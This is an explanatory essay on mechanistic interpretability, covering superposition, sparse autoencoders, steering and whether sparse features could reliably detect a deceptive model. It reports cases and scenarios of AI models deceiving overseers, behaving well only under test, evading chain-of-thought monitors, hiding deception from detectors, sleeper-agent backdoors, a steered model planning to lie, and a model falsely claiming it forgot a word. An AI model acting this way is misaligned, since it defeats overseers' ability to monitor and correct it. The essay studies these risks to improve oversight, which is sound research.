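# Interpretability as a safety strategy: can sparse features give reliable access to what an AI model computes?

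## How a model's internal activity is split into sparse features

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers can look up every number inside it, but they can learn very little from the numbers alone about why the model gave one answer and not another. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain such networks by breaking them into parts people can understand. Its best-known tool in recent years is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a short list of active parts. Ideally, each part stands for one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script, a bug in a program or the Golden Gate Bridge. Some researchers hope to use these parts to catch a model that deceives its users, a hope that depends on a few ideas about how networks store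 information.

### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens, does further processing and adds the results to each token's list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In a large model, an activation has thousands of entries, and you can picture it as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

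Reading a language model one neuron at a time is difficult because few of its neurons have a clear job. Neurons are simple units inside each layer, and each outputs a single number. Clear jobs are more common in image models, where researchers have found neurons for curves and for dog snouts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a very small language model, describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, the requests browsers send to web servers, and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When a polysemantic neuron fires, an observer learns only that one of several unrelated things is present.

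### Superposition

The leading explanation comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They describe features as the units of meaning that a model represents and uses, but acknowledge that the term is hard to define satisfactorily. They first assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. The classic example is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Much evidence fits the hypothesis, though it has exceptions.

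The second assumption, called superposition, is that models store more features than they have dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network that uses these directions can store more features, but the features interfere with each other, because when one is present, its neighbours also appear to be faintly present.

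A two-dimensional example shows how the trade works. Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, using directions of length 1 set 120 degrees apart. To read off a feature, we take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, which measures how far the activation points that way. Two directions 120 degrees apart have a dot product of −0.5, so if the first feature is active at strength 1 and the others are absent, the three read-outs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two should be zero. ReLU, a function neural networks already contain, replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

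Now let more than one feature be active at once, always at strength 1:

| Active features | Raw read-outs | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active, each lowers the other's reading to half its true strength. The three arrows cancel if all the features are active, so the activation is the same as when no feature is active.

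The value of the scheme therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three is present one time in a hundred, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is independently present half the time, 57% do. This is why sparsity, meaning that any given feature is usually absent, matters. Most things a language model might need to represent, such as a particular bridge or a particular programming error, are absent from nearly all text.

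Elhage and colleagues checked that training finds such arrangements. Their toy network is trained to compress *n* features into *m* dimensions and then reconstruct them, with a ReLU at the output. Each feature is zero with a set probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, and errors on more important features count more in the training loss. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when features were common. As the researchers made features rarer, the network began to store extra ones, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in other shapes. Five equally important, rare features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon.

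The mathematics follows the three-spoke example. The expected error is a sum with one term for each possible number of active features, and when features are rare, the terms for zero and one active feature dominate. With one feature active, negative interference adds no error because the ReLU removes it, and a small negative offset before the ReLU also removes slight positive interference. Elhage and colleagues note that without the ReLU, superposition never gives a net benefit.

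Where there was room, the toy networks represented features at right angles if they tend to occur together, and the features that overlapped were ones that exclude each other. This fits what Bricken's group saw in their small language model, where one neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, which seldom appear in the same passage. The toy networks could also compute with features in superposition, at least to take their absolute values, so real models may use superposition for computation as well as storage.

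These results show that superposition can arise in networks trained on data that researchers built from sparse features. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they suspect that some of the neat geometry is an artifact of the toy model. Theorists still use the toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), for instance, distinguishes a partial regime, in which features overlap and the network still drops some of them, from a full regime, in which it keeps them all.

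### The sparse autoencoder

One response to superposition would be to train models that lack it. Bricken's group tried this, even training models in which only one neuron fires at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain why with the example of a model that has one on-off neuron and must predict which of four equally likely, mutually exclusive tokens comes next. If the neuron fires only for the first token, the average prediction error is about 0.8. If it fires for the first two, the error falls to about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. The group therefore chose to leave the model as it is and untangle its activations afterwards.

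If features are directions that add up, each activation **x** should be close to a weighted sum:

**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ **d**ᵢ

Here **b** is a fixed offset, **d**ᵢ is the direction of the i-th part and fᵢ is its strength on this token. There are more directions than dimensions, so many combinations of strengths would give the same sum. Requiring almost all the strengths to be zero makes the problem solvable, but finding an exact solution is still computationally intractable in general, and the directions are unknown at the start. Using only a large set of activations, a sparse autoencoder learns both the directions and a fast way to estimate the strengths. Bricken and colleagues preferred this fairly weak method to stronger ones partly because a stronger method might extract features that the model's own layers could not read.

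The SAE works in two steps. The encoder takes an activation and computes, for each unit i, a dot product with a learned vector **w**ᵢ, adds a learned offset cᵢ and sets the result to zero if it is negative:

fᵢ = ReLU(**w**ᵢ · **x** + cᵢ)

The decoder then multiplies each strength by its direction and adds everything up to get the rebuilt activation **x̂** = **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ **d**ᵢ. Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make this loss as small as possible over millions or billions of activations:

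loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

(This form assumes that each direction has length 1.) The first term penalizes the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the activation and the SAE's output. The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the features the SAE uses, and the number λ sets the balance between the two. An SAE that had found the three spokes above, and used them both to read the activation and to rebuild it, would rebuild a lone feature exactly but a pair at only half its proper length, leaving the other half as reconstruction error.

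Each unit of a trained SAE is called a latent, and the latents and their directions together form its dictionary. Much of the literature also calls the units "features", but McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use "latent" to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the features that the model is supposed to contain. The distinction is worth keeping because the loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents. It has no term for meaning or the model's behaviour, so a low loss doesn't show that the latents match the model's own features.

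The L1 penalty makes an SAE underestimate how strongly features are active, an effect called shrinkage, because it penalizes strength directly. For a single latent with true strength *a* and estimated strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2, so the estimate is too low even when the SAE has identified the feature perfectly. Two later designs avoid shrinkage by separating the decision about which latents are active from the estimate of how strong they are. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero. JumpReLU training usually penalizes the number of active latents (the L0 penalty) instead of their total strength. Because that number changes in jumps, ordinary gradient training can't optimize it directly, and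 the training procedure has to approximate the gradient.

### Names, steering and probes

The latents in a trained dictionary have no labels. To find out what latent 31,164,353 represents, a researcher collects the texts that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common. Nearly all of them mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

People judge interpretability well but slowly. Bricken and colleagues had a team member score latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The samples covered the full range of activation strengths, because even a polysemantic neuron can seem to respond to only one thing at its strongest activations. The scorer rated 412 samples from 162 units. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median sample from a latent scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable.

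When a dictionary has thousands or millions of latents, language models name them. In Bricken and colleagues' method, Anthropic's model Claude reads a set of examples and writes an explanation of the latent. It then uses only that explanation to predict how strongly the latent fires on each token of new text. The score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths, and latents scored much higher than neurons. McDougall and colleagues use a simpler test, in which a model gets the explanation and a shuffled set of passages and must pick out those on which the latent fires. Both tests measure only how well the explanation describes when a latent fires, not what the latent does.

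Researchers study that second question by steering, which means adding or removing a direction in the activations and watching how the model's behaviour changes. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard method for steering with an SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, set one latent to a chosen value within the reconstruction, added the error back unchanged, and let the rest of the model run. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Turning up a latent for code errors made the model invent an error message for a correct program. Turning the same latent down on a faulty program made the model predict the output the program would have had without the bug.

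Templeton and colleagues regard this as compelling evidence that their names match how the model uses the latents. The claim has some support, because they chose the names only from where the latents fire, and the effects appeared in contexts where the latents had been inactive. But the model never reaches ten times the maximum on its own. They also tried a milder intervention, setting latents to zero. When asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the model answers Sacramento. The five latents whose removal hurt that answer most stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which looks very much like the intermediate steps of the inference. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt, so someone looking only at the strongest latents would have missed it. Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat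 cherry-picked", and the method was less informative on some other prompts.

A linear probe is the older and simpler alternative to an SAE. To test whether a model represents that a statement is false, for example, researchers collect the model's activations on true and false statements, label them, and fit a classifier that compares a weighted sum of each activation's entries with a threshold. This takes little compute and targets the concept directly, but it requires labelled examples and finds only one concept at a time, which someone must have thought of in advance. An SAE needs no labels and learns its whole dictionary of features at once, but it takes much more compute, and the dictionary may not include the concept of interest.

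Templeton and colleagues made a limited comparison between latents and directions built from the same few examples that had led them to those latents. They computed each direction by subtracting the activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended. As they acknowledge, results from so few examples are weak evidence about how a properly trained probe would perform.

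### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

*Towards Monosemanticity* studied a very small language model, with one layer and 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one with 4,096 in detail. One of its latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. No single neuron resembled this latent, but an SAE trained on a second model, which differed only in its random starting point, contained a close counterpart. When the researchers scrambled the original model's weights and trained an SAE on the result, most of the latents either tracked single tokens or made no sense to them, so the structure did not come from the text alone.

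They also measured how much of the layer's work the dictionary preserved by replacing the true activations with the SAE's output and checking how much worse the model predicted text. The loss rose by 21% as much as it would if the layer's contribution were deleted, which is usually described as recovering 79% of the loss. Their largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. They warn against reading such figures as the share of the model explained, because they expect a long tail of rarer features, with each further gain requiring more and more latents. Larger dictionaries also divided features more finely. The smallest had a single latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The next size up had three, one of which responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

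It was unclear whether this approach would work on a widely used model until Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on activations from its middle layer, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest.

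Many latents were far more abstract than any in the one-layer model. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fired on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, even though the SAE was trained only on text. Another latent fired on functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling other functions. The dictionaries were incomplete, since nobody could find latents for many things the model could discuss.

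People who work on AI safety took notice of latents for unsafe code, backdoors, flattery, secrecy, manipulation, biological weapons, and "treacherous turns", in which someone seems cooperative until they have the upper hand. The researchers could also steer the model with these latents. When they set the secrecy latent to five times its maximum, Claude's written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user. In another test, they told the model to forget a word. A model of this kind cannot do that, but it replied that it had. When they raised a latent for inner conflict, its reply instead revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget.

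Templeton and colleagues were more cautious about these results than some enthusiastic readers were. They point out that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A model trained on human writing has read many stories of betrayal and should have a representation of it. The texts that most strongly activated the "treacherous turns" latent were about companies that change their terms after a takeover and prosecutors who break promises, and had little to do with AI. They also write that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful. In their view, it would be useful to learn when such latents become active in ordinary use.

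### After 2024

Later work has mostly tried to explain how a model computes as well as what it represents. A plain SAE describes one layer at one moment, but a feature may be spread over several layers. Transcoders are similar to SAEs, but they predict the output of a layer's block of neurons from its input, so their latents describe a step of processing. Crosscoders learn one dictionary for several layers together, and cross-layer transcoders combine the two ideas. Researchers use these tools to draw attribution graphs, which show the latents that led to a particular prediction. Explaining the whole model is harder than explaining single predictions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call superposition in the model's weights a central obstacle. Where directions overlap, the weights contain connections between features that are only by-products of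 the overlap, and anyone reading the weights has to distinguish these from the real ones.

The largest public collection of such tools is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, according to *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) by Neuronpedia, the website that hosts its interactive demonstrations. It includes JumpReLU SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both their original and chat versions. The dictionaries have about 16,000 to 1 million latents, and the SAEs target roughly 10 to 150 active latents per token. Training also used a Matryoshka loss, which makes nested portions of the dictionary each contribute to the reconstruction. This helps reduce feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a more general one should cover, so the general one does not activate in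 those cases.

The engineering has advanced considerably since the one-layer model, but McDougall and colleagues report no consensus on how to reliably measure an SAE's quality. They also still list as an open problem whether SAEs can beat simple baselines on practical tasks. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team says it has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" and is releasing the suite in the hope that others will find it useful.

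## The argument from features to safety

The main safety hope for these tools concerns deception. A model that was out to mislead its overseers could give the right answer in every test, so the overseers would want to check what it computes as well as what it writes. The argument that sparse features would let them do this has six premises:

1. A model's behaviour alone cannot rule out that it is deceptive.
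2. Its internal activity is harder to fake than its outputs.
3. That activity breaks down into features.
4. Researchers can find all the features.
5. They can tell what each feature means.
6. Dangerous conduct would show in the features.

People draw conclusions of very different strength from premises like these. The strongest is a guarantee: having read every feature, researchers could certify that a model will never deceive anyone. A more modest hope is a check-up that finds most problems before a model goes into use. The weakest conclusion is that features give overseers one more source of evidence, which may catch some cases that other tests miss. All of them start from the premise about behaviour, since nobody would need to look inside a model whose behaviour told them everything. They differ in how much they need of the rest:

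| Premise | Guarantee | Check-up | One more source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internals are harder to fake | Must be impossible to fake | Must be hard to fake | Must mislead in different cases from outputs |
| Internals break into features | All of them | The parts that matter for danger | Some useful part |
| Researchers can find every feature | Yes | No, unless the dangerous ones are the ones they miss | No |
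| Researchers can read the features | Every one | Those that bear on danger | Some |
| Danger shows in the features | Always | Usually | Sometimes |

### What a model's behaviour can show

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei compares questioning a model about deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You might learn something from how they answer, but you wouldn't rely on it.

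Testing has limits even when a model isn't deceptive. If the model misbehaves on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss the problem is (1 − p)ⁿ. With one bad input in a million, 100,000 tests would find nothing about 90% of the time, yet a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. A deceptive model that could distinguish tests from ordinary use might behave well in every test and badly elsewhere, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

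Overseers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that this is a much easier place to look for deception than the model's internals. He doesn't expect a network to plan a takeover in a single pass through its layers, so he thinks a model of roughly human ability would have to write down some of its plan. He put the probability that models would reason in fairly readable language at about 60%. Fabien Roger, who had proposed that hypothesis, put it at 20%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, replied in the comments that a model doesn't have to write down its deception legibly. If it did, training it to stop might instead teach it to hide the deception better.

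Evidence from 2026 gives some support to that worry. OpenAI's model card for its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well overseers can monitor the model's written reasoning, as quoted in The Stack's article *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The measure is how much incriminating information the reasoning contains when the model misbehaves, according to the system card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. In its September 2026 safety overview of Astra, OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

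According to the same overview, however, the findings on evasion come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitor, and Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. So Charbel-Raphaël's argument about elaborate plans may still hold for now, though overseers have less reason to rely on it than before Astra.

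A change in architecture could weaken it further. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly so the model can do more work before it writes anything. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies copying OpenAI and going further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Charbel-Raphaël also recommends avoiding designs that reason in activations instead of text. If companies adopt them anyway, overseers will have more reason to look inside models, but more of what they need to understand will be in activations, which are harder to read than text.

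### Whether internals are harder to fake

Developers mostly train a model on what it writes, so rewarding honest-sounding answers can produce a model that only sounds honest. If nobody also rewards innocent-looking activations, training puts no direct pressure on the model to disguise them. Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the data that researchers hold back from training to judge the result fairly. He infers that companies should be very hesitant to train their production models on features or circuits. They also shouldn't consult interpretability results too often while adjusting a training run, because each look passes a little information about the test into the training.

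Companies may find it hard not to train against a deception detector, because that is an obvious use for one. Hubinger sees this use as part of the appeal of interpretability, which might let developers select directly for the thought processes they want. But such training rewards any change that stops the detector from flagging deception, so a model that still deceived in a way the detector couldn't detect would score as well as one that had stopped deceiving.

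Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, finds the argument from internals compelling at first sight. But he calls it an "isolated demand for rigor" because its supporters see the deep flaws in behavioural tests and assume that interpretability has none as serious. Superposition, reconstruction error and wrongly named features limit what researchers can conclude about any model. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

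Nanda once held the view he criticises, even in its strongest form, that interpretability is the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He wrote his criticism in response to Amodei's essay, then corrected the framing after he read the essay more closely and saw that Amodei doesn't explicitly make that claim.

His argument shows that internals can mislead, but not that they mislead as often as outputs do. Companies work hard to make commercial chatbots seem friendly, so a chatbot's answers about its own goals may tell us less than those of the lightly trained models in many published experiments. Its activations have been under less pressure to look good. That advantage is enough to make examining them a useful extra test, but far from enough for a guarantee.

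### A guarantee over every feature

The most ambitious version of the argument comes from Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and helped found the field of mechanistic interpretability. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) says that for safety we want to make claims such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim covers every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data, whereas machine learning normally deals with average performance on data similar to the training data. Olah suggests that researchers might be able to go through a complete set of features one by one and so, in some sense, cover everything the model can do.

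Elhage and colleagues had already set out the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Nobody can inspect every activation a model might have, since even 1,000 on-or-off features would allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, but a list of those features would have only 1,000 entries. If the features account for everything the model computes, every input has to act through them. Researchers could then study how the weights connect the features and try to show that the model contains no circuits of certain kinds, where a circuit is a group of connected features that perform a task together.

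A complete list of features would also help with problems nobody has thought to test for, which Elhage and colleagues call "unknown unknowns". Linear probes would miss these problems.

"Toy Models of Superposition" calls any method that lets researchers enumerate a model's features a "solution to superposition". If a model has no superposition and each feature has its own neuron, listing the neurons is enough. When there is superposition, someone who knew all the feature directions could very probably work out which few were active at any moment, and so rewrite the model's activity as that of a larger model with a neuron for each feature. Without such a solution, even simple checks can go wrong. For example, an overseer might flag any activation that points in roughly the same direction as known examples of deception, but directions overlap in superposition, so an unrelated feature could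 also be flagged.

Olah calls the plan "highly speculative", with a significant chance of failing, and says it depends on solving both superposition and the problem of scale. He has two hopes for scale. The first is that features come in families. Some small language models, for example, contain neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language, and people could understand the pattern without studying every neuron. The second is that AI systems could do the analysis. He would prefer humans to do it where possible, because relying on AI means trusting one system to audit another, and the ways around that problem might make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods.

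People would probably need the help, because there would be so much to read. In a comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, estimated that even a very successful explanation of a trillion-parameter model would be at least 100 million words long, or about 200,000 pages.

Charbel-Raphaël argues that even a complete, correctly labelled list of features wouldn't let researchers certify a model as safe, because a feature is neither dangerous nor safe in itself. A feature for guns may mean only that the model can recognise a gun. The danger lies in abilities such as hacking, which involve many features at once, and a model could deceive people even if no single part of it looked suspicious.

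This objection challenges the reason enumeration looks feasible, which is that researchers could check a manageable list of features instead of an astronomical number of combinations. If the danger lies in the combinations, they would have to check those too. A billion features would form about 500 quadrillion pairs, and deception might involve dozens of features. Many pairs may have no meaningful connection in the weights, and Elhage and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by aiming to rule out circuits as well as single features. But researchers would still need a way to recognise a deceptive circuit, and Charbel-Raphaël doesn't think that moving from features to circuits solves the problem.

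A dangerous tendency may also leave no trace until something triggers it. Hubinger points out that a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model might have no plan to seize power because it had never had an opportunity, and still do so when one came. Charbel-Raphaël gives a related example using sleeper agents, which are models that researchers have trained to behave normally until a secret trigger appears. He expects that an SAE trained only on such a model's activations without the trigger would have no latent for the deception. He suggests that someone try this experiment, and concedes that the comparison might be a bit unfair.

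Nanda objects that it is very hard to prove that something isn't there. Researchers who find no deception circuit can't easily tell whether the model has none or they missed it, and it isn't clear what percentage of a model they would need to understand before they could stop worrying. One suggestion is to run only the part of the model that researchers understand, which would exclude anything that might be hidden in the rest. With current SAEs this wouldn't be safe, because the exact strengths of the latents can carry information that is missing from their labels.

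Nanda has largely given up on this version of the project. In Rob Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability "is probably dead". Nanda makes an exception for what large numbers of capable AI systems might achieve as researchers, which he says he can't predict. They might, for example, inspect every latent in detail. People would then face Olah's question of whether they could trust those systems.

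### A check-up that finds most problems

Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" for AI models that is closer to a medical test than to a mathematical proof. It would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users get round a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, use further training to address the problems they found, and scan it again. He expects such tests to become a key part of how companies decide whether to release their most capable models.

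This plan can tolerate gaps in the dictionary, and the gaps are very large. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that even a small model may contain a billion or more, which would mean that about 3% had been found. The true share may be lower, because most of the latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were dead, leaving about 12 million working ones. Some of those may not match any feature of the model.

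Whether a partial dictionary is good enough depends on which features it lacks. A scan that covered a small share of a model's features could still catch most deception if the relevant features were common and easy to find. Even a much larger dictionary could miss them if they were rare, or if training had pushed them into forms the tools detect poorly. Nanda thinks models contain some clean structure and a long, messy tail of special cases and partly learned patterns. He guesses that important capabilities such as deception belong to the clean part, but he says he can't be sure.

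Amodei says Anthropic's goal is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, now less than three months away. He also bets strongly that interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035). The two statements are compatible if the earlier goal covers less advanced models or sets a lower standard, but he doesn't define "reliably" or "most".

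He was already worried that the later dates would be too late. In the same essay he wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he called it basically unacceptable to be totally ignorant of how they work. But he thinks partial progress in interpretability still helps, because each advance lets people diagnose more problems.

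### One more source of evidence

Nanda's position depends least on the six premises. He doesn't expect any current approach, whether it studies a model's behaviour or its internals, to make safeguards against superintelligence highly reliable. He recommends using several imperfect methods together, so that one may catch what another misses.

A second test adds more when its mistakes overlap less with those of the first. Suppose behavioural tests miss one deceptive model in five, and a check on internals misses half of all deceptive models. If the mistakes are unrelated, only one deceptive model in ten gets past both, so even a fairly weak internal check helps. If the internal check fails on every model that the behavioural tests miss, it adds nothing. This is why Amodei's advice to keep interpretability out of training applies even to this modest use.

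Nanda suggests several ways to use such evidence. Probes take little enough compute to run all the time, and an alarm from one could trigger a slower check that takes more compute, such as having another language model read the chain of thought. Researchers might use SAEs to look for things nobody expected, though this would take more compute than probes. They could also use steering to make a model less likely to treat a situation as a test, then watch how it behaves. And when a model does something strange, such as adding a security hole to important code, researchers might use interpretability to find possible explanations, which they could check by other means. None of these uses requires a complete dictionary, and some don't require SAEs.

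He is more hopeful about showing that a model is misaligned than about showing that it is safe. Amodei goes further and thinks interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that an AI system is dangerous. Charbel-Raphaël, by contrast, writes that if a company announced it had discovered deception in one of its models, the discovery would probably have come mainly from ordinary prompting.

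### Whether other methods would do the job better

That prediction reflects Charbel-Raphaël's more general complaint that anything you want to do with interpretability can probably be done better without it. He argues that people who want to know whether a model can deceive should test it in situations where deception would be advantageous, and that people who want companies to cooperate on safety should work on cooperation directly. He also worries that interpretability attracts too many new researchers and gives a false sense of control.

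In a later review of his post, he wrote that SAEs had worked better than he expected and that enumerating features might be possible after all. He also withdrew most of his claim that publishing interpretability research is harmful. He kept his central complaint, though with less confidence about the future. He couldn't name a technique from mechanistic interpretability that beat more conventional methods at a practical goal on a realistic task, although he mentioned a claim that one commercial project had done so with SAEs.

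Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objects to judging new science this way. He points out that nobody could have described the useful applications of electricity before anyone understood it. He also rejects the idea that people could avoid studying an AI's internals by making it safe by design, because he thinks designing a safe network requires understanding what happens inside it. His argument is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't help a company decide whether its current model is safe to release.

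Olah has a more specific reason to distrust shortcuts. He says it is easy to start with a plausible guess about a network and then find misleading evidence for it. For example, image models often contain a dog-head detector, preceded by layers that detect snouts, fur and eyes. A linear probe trained to find dog heads would also succeed in those earlier layers, because the parts together predict the head well, even though the model hasn't yet formed a feature for the head. Such a probe may be good enough for an overseer who only wants an alarm, but its success doesn't show that the model represents the concept at that point.

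The most direct defence of partial understanding is *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Charbel-Raphaël. It concedes that a network could in principle hide deception from every method, but expects the networks that training actually produces to hide it much less well. It also concedes that researchers are unlikely to understand every neuron in a model, but argues that they don't need to. Engineers can tell whether a bridge will stand without tracking every crystal in the steel, because these details affect the bridge only through a few measurable large-scale properties. If neural networks have a similar separation between scales, then deception, as a high-level behaviour, might show up among the handful of high-level processes active on each token, and checking for it could take little compute.

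The reply presents this story as plausible, but with less than even odds of being true. That is enough to rebut the claim that interpretability could never help, but not to support a guarantee. Even a check-up would require evidence that real models have this separation and that the tools identify the right high-level processes.

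## What reliable access would have to mean

An overseer who relies on a feature treats a number, such as the strength of a latent named "deception", as evidence about what the model is doing. In 2024, Anthropic set out many of the conditions for trusting such evidence when it sketched how a developer might argue that a very capable model was safe to use. The sketch is hypothetical and not company policy. In it, the developer trains SAEs on every layer, picks out latents related to deception or harmful plans, and monitors them whenever the model runs. Anthropic assumed the experiments would turn out well, but still didn't think the argument fully succeeded.

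### Seven conditions

1. Coverage: the dictionary includes latents for the dangerous things the model might do.
2. Stability: a latent keeps its meaning from one conversation to the next, and another SAE trained on the same model finds it too.
3. Correct naming: the name fits everything that makes the latent fire.
4. Causal relevance: whatever the latent represents helps to produce the behaviour.
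5. Validity on unfamiliar inputs: the reading still works on kinds of text that nobody tested.
6. Affordable cost: the overseer can pay for the computing and for the people who follow up alarms.
7. Survival: the latent keeps its meaning when the developer trains the model further.

If the dictionary lacks the relevant latent, the overseer sees no alarm, just as if the model were harmless. Reconstruction error can reveal that something is missing, but not whether it is dangerous. Anthropic has sketched a way to address this by counting training examples. The developer measures how many examples it takes to plant a backdoor (a harmful response to a secret trigger) and how often something must occur before an SAE learns a latent for it. The developer then trains the SAE on enough of the model's original training data to pick up any such backdoor. Anthropic reasons that accidental misbehaviour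 should need more examples than a deliberate backdoor, so the SAE should pick that up too. Anthropic concedes that the number of examples might be impractically large.

A model may also have no feature for a behavior such as deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside so that another can attack. The program may find each one by searching through possible moves, with no part that represents the tactic. Smith et al. doubt that language models work exactly this way, but a model's deceptions could similarly lack a common internal cause.

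An overseer can test stability across dictionaries by training a second SAE and comparing the two. A change in the model's representations within a conversation is harder to notice. Anthropic worries that these representations might shift over a long text until the model could plan in a form that the latents don't detect, and the overseer would again see nothing unusual.

Some naming errors are easy to spot because they cause false alarms. A latent named "intent to carry out a harmful plan" will probably also fire when the model writes about a fictional villain such as Voldemort, and the overseer will notice. But if a latent named "fictional villains" also fires on the model's own plans, nobody will be watching it. Anthropic's sketch leaves the naming to an AI model too weak to deceive its developers. If naming the subtlest latents required a stronger model, the developers would face Olah's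 problem of trusting one AI system to audit another.

A latent with a plausible label may still track only something that tends to accompany deception, such as talk of tests. Watching when it fires can't rule this out, so the developer in Anthropic's sketch switches off the suspicious latents in models trained to misbehave and checks that the misbehaviour stops. Car makers face a similar demand under ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles. It calls for an analysis of causes and effects, which Priyadershi et al. (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, interpret as requiring evidence about interventions, not just correlations. A latent used only as an alarm doesn't strictly need such evidence. Smith and colleagues point out that a feature for false statements could help detect lies even if it were only a by-product of lying. But the correlation might break in a new situation, and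 the overseer might not find out.

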